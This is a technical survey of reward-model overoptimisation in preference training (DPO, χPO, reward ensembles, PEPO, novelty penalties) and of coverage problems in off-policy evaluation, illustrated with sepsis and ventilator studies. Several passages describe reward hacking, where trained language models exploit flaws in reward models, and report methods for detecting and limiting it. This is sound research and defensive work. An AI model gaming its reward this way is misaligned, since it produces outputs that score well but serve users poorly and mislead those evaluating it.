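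In practice, DPO overoptimises much as other methods do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-style methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply. Stopping training at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not select the best model.

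### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues' remedy, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. The new expression is the derivative of ½(z − 1)² + z log z, so χPO penalises the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the rearrangement requires. In the four-answer example, χPO gives the standard answer a probability of over 99% and the worthless unusual one about 0.5%, even with the same wrong reward.

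The chi-squared divergence is a natural penalty because it measures coverage. The average ratio over a policy's own responses, C_π = E_π[π/π_ref], equals 1 + 2D_χ². If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most ε√C_π. After we subtract the penalty, the possible overestimate is at most

ε√C_π − β(C_π − 1)/2 ≤ ε²/(2β) + β/2

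however large C_π becomes. A KL penalty gives no such limit because it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of C_π.

This leads to a guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage. With a suitable β, the regret against any comparison policy π⋆ satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2R_max) · √( C_π⋆ log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, R_max is the largest true reward, V_max limits the differences between implicit rewards, and Π is the set of candidate policies. The best β depends on C_π⋆, which the developer doesn't know, and choosing β without it changes √C_π⋆ to C_π⋆ in the bound. The exponential factor is also large, since raising R_max from 2 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by at least 55.

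The guarantee assumes that the compared responses come from π_ref, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that Π contains the best policy for the penalised objective. The Bradley-Terry model excludes circular preferences, but people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be arbitrary, including circular ones, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

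They tested χPO on summarising posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a common baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
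| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At each method's best setting, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, which is useful when nobody can judge enough outputs to tune β well. Part of that advantage comes from its stronger penalty at the same β.

### Fresh responses and fresh labels

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) explains why sampling from the policy during training helps. DPO needs data that cover every candidate policy, whereas methods that generate new responses as they train need coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

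DPO's loss can be the same for two policies that give very different probabilities to responses nobody compared. Suppose the reference model gives each of two compared responses a probability of 0.3. One policy gives the winner 0.54 and the loser 0.06, leaving the other responses with their original total of 0.4. Another gives them 0.009 and 0.001, and the rest 0.99. The winner is nine times as likely as the loser under both policies, so DPO's loss is the same, even though the second policy almost always produces a response that nobody compared. Sampling from the second policy would reveal this immediately, and a KL penalty computed on each policy's samples would be larger for the second policy.

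These samples need no human labels because they only measure how far the policy has moved. They don't correct the reward model, and a limited KL divergence can still allow very poor coverage. In the one-in-a-million example, the KL-optimal policy has a divergence of under 14 but a coverage coefficient of nearly a million. New human comparisons of the policy's own responses would show that the response in this example is overrated, but they cost more.

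### Pessimism about the reward

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rewards that are linear in known features. It proves that the policy that maximises the best-fitting reward can fail even when the fit is good. The paper's alternative, like Zhan and colleagues' method, scores each policy by its lowest value over a set of plausible rewards. This alternative achieves a nearly optimal rate if the comparisons cover the features of the target policy's responses.

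Coverage here depends on how the features of the two responses in each pair differ. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a linear reward to comparisons is logistic regression on this difference. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, the data contain no information about the value of length, even if length varies a lot from prompt to prompt. The algorithm is hard to apply faithfully to a large language model because the model's features change during training.

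An ensemble of reward models is a more practical way to estimate uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

where the average is over the ensemble. A very large β gives the mean score and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

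Suppose eight of ten models score a response 1 and two score it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the lowest score is 0. With β = 0.05, the full formula gives 0.08. The Gaussian version gives about −0.98, which is lower than any model's score, because the scores are far from Gaussian. But if all ten models wrongly score the response 1, every rule returns 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members tend to make similar errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds (the random starting points of the original training) did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seeds. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models works when they are unbiased, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may all favour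 the same flawed responses.

If half of the error variance is shared, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error only to 77% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 71%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between judges. Shared errors do harm only when they vary from one response to another, since an error that raises all the scores for a prompt equally leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

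*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model using rewards based on the judgements of several evaluator models. The model's accuracy on GSM8K improved at first and then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a single evaluator.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, instead trains an ensemble of policies, each with a DPO-like objective on a separate part of the data. It weights each response by roughly the lowest probability that any policy gives it, so a response gets a high weight only if all the policies find it likely. Unlike χPO, PEPO doesn't require the compared responses to come from the reference model. On a dataset of responses from many other models, PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, against 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. But PEPO's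 guarantee treats every prompt and response separately, and its bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. That bound is extremely large for language, so the evidence for PEPO is mainly experimental.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Other methods look for unusual responses directly. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with an information bottleneck. The model compresses each response into a short internal code, and training penalises information in the code that does not help to predict preferences. This is meant to remove misleading features such as length. They found that responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had codes far from those of ordinary responses, so they penalise the distance

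√( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where s is the response's code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting model's responses. The penalty is large in directions where ordinary responses vary little, as with the coverage coefficient for linear features.

On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the full method was compared against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. It won 65% of comparisons and lost 11% on helpfulness prompts, and won 34% and lost 27% on harmlessness prompts, where the bottleneck without the distance penalty lost more often than it won. Against the average of a reward-model ensemble, the full method won 38% and lost 20% on helpfulness. These results depend on GPT-4's judgement of which response was better. The method assumes that harmful errors appear as outliers in the bottleneck's code. If the bottleneck discards the feature that distinguishes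 a bad response, the distance penalty will miss that response.

Yu, Wu and Block apply a novelty penalty, which they call "caution", to best-of-N selection. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and they subtract its prediction error from the reward:

r̂(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the vector of features and P is the network's prediction. The network should predict familiar responses well and unfamiliar ones badly. It was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems and tested on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy with 512 candidates.

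| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model works best, so some of the benefit comes from choosing typical answers, whatever their predicted reward. In one of the team's examples, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the penalty favoured answers in the usual format. Choosing typical answers works if the language model's typical answer is fairly good, but it would also rule out a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

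The penalty also depends on the predictor being imperfect. Larger predictor networks reproduced the features more accurately but gave lower accuracy on GSM8K, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. Prediction error is therefore a useful warning sign, but it has no fixed relation to the error in the reward. Yu, Wu and Block's proof that their method improves on ordinary best-of-N selection covers only a simplified linear setting.

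## Checking coverage before a policy is used

A coverage coefficient compares the data with the state-action pairs a policy would visit, and nobody can observe those visits until the policy runs. With only the dataset, an analyst can still examine the importance weights, which are large for records that the new policy would produce more often than the old one. The usual summary of n weights is the effective sample size:

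ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of trajectories, n, if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest combined. Suppose one of 100 trajectories has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5. The weights sum to 99.5 and their squares sum to 2,524.75, so the effective sample size is 99.5²/2,524.75, or about 3.9. A weighted average of these returns is roughly as noisy as a plain average of four trajectories.

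A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust a weighted estimate. A high one is only weak evidence in the estimate's favour, because capping the largest weight at 5 would raise the effective sample size from 3.9 to about 60 without adding any records. Some clinical studies compress their weights in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, for example, applies a logarithm and a normalising function to keep long products of ratios in range. This makes the estimate more stable, but it may no longer estimate the new policy's return.

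### A perfect score with half the policy missing

In the earlier example, the records contain only action a and the target policy takes action b half the time. Every weight is 0.5, so the effective sample size is (0.5n)²/(0.25n) = n, the highest possible value. The formula measures how unequal the recorded weights are, so the lack of records for b does not lower the result.

The average weight exposes the problem because its expected value falls short of 1 by the probability that the target policy takes an unsupported action, which is one half here. Analysts often rescale the weights to average 1 before reporting them, which removes the shortfall.

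A rare action can produce the same pattern by chance. If the behaviour policy takes b once in 1,000 decisions, each record of b has a weight of 500. About 37% of datasets with 1,000 records contain no b, giving an average weight of 0.5 and an effective sample size of 1,000. Another 37% contain exactly one b, giving an average weight of 1 and an effective sample size of 4. Average weight and effective sample size should therefore be read together, but a low average weight still doesn't show whether an action is rare or impossible.

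### When the behaviour policy is unknown

Physicians don't record how likely they were to choose another drug, as a recommender system can, so *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* estimates these probabilities by averaging the observed actions in each state. The study then compares the mortality predicted for the physicians' own policy with the actual mortality of held-out patients. A mismatch would show that something is wrong, but a match is little evidence that predictions for a policy that acts differently are accurate.

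An estimated behaviour policy can also hide missing support. Suppose half the patients in some state are frail. Physicians never give frail patients drug B, and they give it to half of the others. If the state description leaves out frailty, B's estimated propensity is 25%. For a target policy that always gives B, each record of B then has a weight of 4, and the average weight is 1, as it would be with full support. With frailty included, the weight is 2 and the average is 0.5, which shows that half the patients lack support.

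Small errors in the estimated propensities multiply over many steps. If the estimates are 5% too low at each of 20 steps, the trajectory's weight is 2.8 times too large. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) describes importance sampling as unreliable in its setting partly because the behaviour policy has to be learned. It tests its policy in a learned model of patients instead, so the evaluation depends on how well that model extrapolates.

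### Why overlap fades as charts get longer

Adding frailty to the chart fixed one problem, but adding everything can make the treatment too predictable. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict positivity limits how accurately anyone can predict a treatment from the patient's records, and long records can quickly push accuracy past that limit.

Suppose half the patients receive a treatment, and the chart lists 100 independent traits, each present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Each trait alone only weakly predicts treatment. But each trait present multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.5, and each trait absent divides them by 1.5. A typical treated patient has 60 of the traits and lacks 40, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Almost no patients like this one went untreated. Counting traits would correctly identify whether a patient was treated in about 98% of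 cases.

Real traits are correlated, which weakens the effect. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case in which overlap holds for the whole chart. Physicians base their choice only on a short summary of the chart, such as three measurements, and every value of that summary leaves some chance of each treatment. The rest of the chart then doesn't help predict the treatment. An analyst needs to ask physicians whether they decide this way.

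### Learned treatments for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and intensive-care physicians treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested how well standard methods could evaluate a learned policy for dosing both treatments. They used records of 19,275 patients, divided into four-hour intervals, with 25 possible dose combinations per interval. The reward, assigned at the end of each patient's record, was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

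The learned policy picks one dose combination in each state, so a patient's weight is zero unless every recorded dose matches the policy's choice. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had non-zero weights. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, and the formula above cannot give a higher number. Short stays are easier to match, so the matched patients stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the physicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

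When so few patients were treated as a policy recommends, an estimator can rank a useless policy above better ones. One weighted estimator rated never treating anyone above every other policy, including the physicians' own, because the only patients who matched it had needed no fluids or vasopressors and were at low risk to begin with.

Relying on a fitted model produced a different error, an overestimate of the learned policy's value. The model's estimate was about 70, but with a discount of 0.95 per interval and stays of 13 intervals, even a policy that saved every patient would be worth only about 51. The learned policy scored higher than the physicians with a doubly robust estimator, which uses the model, but not with an estimator that didn't use the model.

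Another common check plots mortality against the gap between the recorded dose and the dose the policy recommends. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, but this is weak evidence for the policy because Gottesman and colleagues got nearly the same curve for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to agree with the physicians on the patients who survive.

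The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm assigned a higher value to an option with almost no records. This extrapolation error, described in earlier sections, could kill patients if the policies were used.

Coverage is still a problem in some recent studies of narrower questions. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another drug. They tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin as the rule recommended, only 338 started it in the recommended hour.

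The weighted estimate favoured the rule in the combined data. In the 628 held-out patients from the original hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval from −48 to 129. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). The results were not statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. More recently, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This weakens the case for the rule, though a general finding about earlier use may not apply to a rule that picks the hour for each patient.

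It is common to compare patients by how closely their care resembled a system's advice. Patients whose care resembled the advice of VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one group and 3.1 more in another. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned those patients to care that followed the advice, so the difference may come from how ill they were.

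*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports that the importance weights for its language-model policy gave an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 held-out patients. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight, even though a cap had altered 47% of the per-step ratios. Lee et al. rely instead on fitted Q evaluation and correctly note that its sample size is a separate matter, since it can learn from single decisions without matching whole courses of treatment. But it still needs records of the state-action pairs that the policy would visit, and the weights don't show whether those records exist.

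*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) proposes a minimum effective sample size of 10% of the data. In its registry of 129,000 stroke patients, the effective sample size fell to 0.21% because only 2.5% of patients had received the drug in question. A fixed percentage is an odd standard because precision depends on the number of patients, and 10% is 50 patients in a dataset of 500 but 10,000 in a dataset of 100,000.

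### Why a held-out set does not settle it

In supervised learning, a test set measures a classifier's error directly. The error rate on 1,000 new records is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error rate, with 95% confidence, for any classifier chosen before the records are examined. An analyst with several candidates can compare their scores.

A value function has no such score, because no record contains the true value of a state-action pair under the new policy. The closest substitute is the squared gap between a candidate f and its own one-step target. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the reason this fails:

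E_D[ ( f(s, a) − target )² ] = E_D[ e_f² ] + E_D[ Var( target | s, a ) ]

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which the analyst wants to know. The second is noise from the random next state. In supervised learning the noise is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But here the target contains f, so a candidate can reduce the noise by giving different next states similar values. This is why, in the earlier example of a treatment that leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, a false function had a lower error (0.25) than the correct one (0.5). Removing the noise directly would require two independent outcomes from the same starting point, and a patient can't be treated twice from the same moment.

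Jiang and Xie point out that even with good coverage and only two candidates, one of them exactly right, the standard methods cannot identify it without a further class of functions to estimate the noise. Fitted Q evaluation also needs a function class, a network design and a stopping point. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, because tuning the learner requires an evaluator that itself needs tuning.

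*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) introduces the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), which compares candidate value functions two at a time. It puts state-action pairs in the same group if each candidate's rounded value is the same for all of them. It then averages the targets within each group and measures how far each candidate is from those averages. If values range from 0 to 10 and are rounded to steps of 0.5, there are at most about 400 groups, however many states there are.

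In the treatment example, the false function values the two later states at 0.5 and 1.5. All first visits fall into one group, where both functions predict 1 and have an average target of 1. At the second visit, the average targets are 0 and 2. The correct function matches them and scores zero, while the false one is off by 0.5 in each state. Averaging the targets before squaring the errors removes the noise. With more than two candidates, each candidate's score is its worst result across all its pairings.

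BVFT needs at least one candidate to be close to the truth. This requirement is mild, because no selection method can help if every candidate is bad. Its coverage requirement is harder to check. For every grouping of state-action pairs that the tournament creates, the data must cover what the policy would visit in a simplified process where all pairs in a group behave alike.

Zhang and Jiang made the method practical by trying several rounding steps and keeping the one with the smallest loss. On Atari games, it sometimes needed a twentieth as much data as selection by fitted Q evaluation. It did worse on tasks with continuous actions because the learners' value functions were often very inaccurate, so for those tasks Zhang and Jiang used it to choose among the outputs of several evaluation methods.

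Van der Laan and colleagues avoid the groups. They multiply the gap between each candidate and its target by the difference between that candidate and a rival, then average the product over held-out records. Noise averages out because it is never squared. They also subtract a penalty in case no candidate is exactly right. One version of the method requires a condition on how the policy's transitions interact with the data distribution. Another drops that condition but requires an estimate of d^π/d^D, so it again depends on coverage.

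### What new data can settle, and what it costs

Deliberate randomisation during logging gives each action a nonzero chance of being chosen, and analysts know that chance without having to estimate it. Suppose a clinic's physicians would otherwise always prescribe drug A, but the clinic uses a fair coin to choose between A and B for 2% of patients. Among 10,000 patients, about 100 will receive B, enough to estimate its success rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. If B's success rate is 30 points lower than A's, about 30 more treatments will fail than if everyone had received A.

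Randomising at this rate covers single departures from current practice much better than sustained ones, because only one patient in 10,000 would receive B at both of two given visits. A hospital can randomise only between treatments that its physicians consider acceptable, so the most novel recommendations stay outside the support.

Labels are most useful for cases where the new policy differs from the practice recorded in the data. If the policy agrees with current practice in 95% of cases, 400 randomly chosen cases will include about 20 disagreements, and a success rate estimated from 20 cases has a standard error of about 11 points. Choosing all 400 from the disagreements reduces this to 2.5 points. For a chatbot, people can judge the new responses before any user sees them, but in medicine, the outcome of a treatment is known only after someone receives it. A panel of physicians can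 review the recommendations first, which would probably have caught the advice to undertreat the sickest sepsis patients, but their review can't establish how patients would actually respond. Retraining the policy can also change which cases it disagrees on, and the labelling then has to start again.

Staged deployment usually begins with a silent phase, in which the system records its advice and nobody follows it. This takes few resources and shows how often the policy disagrees with current practice, but not what outcomes the advice would produce or what states patients would reach by following it. The next stage applies the policy to a small, randomly chosen group of patients. This is the only direct test of the policy's return, but it requires many patients. Detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,500 patients in each group,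 and each additional candidate policy tested at the same time needs its own group. Small early stages limit the number of people exposed to a bad policy, but they can miss rare harms. If a policy seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a first stage of 300 patients has a 74% chance of including no such case.
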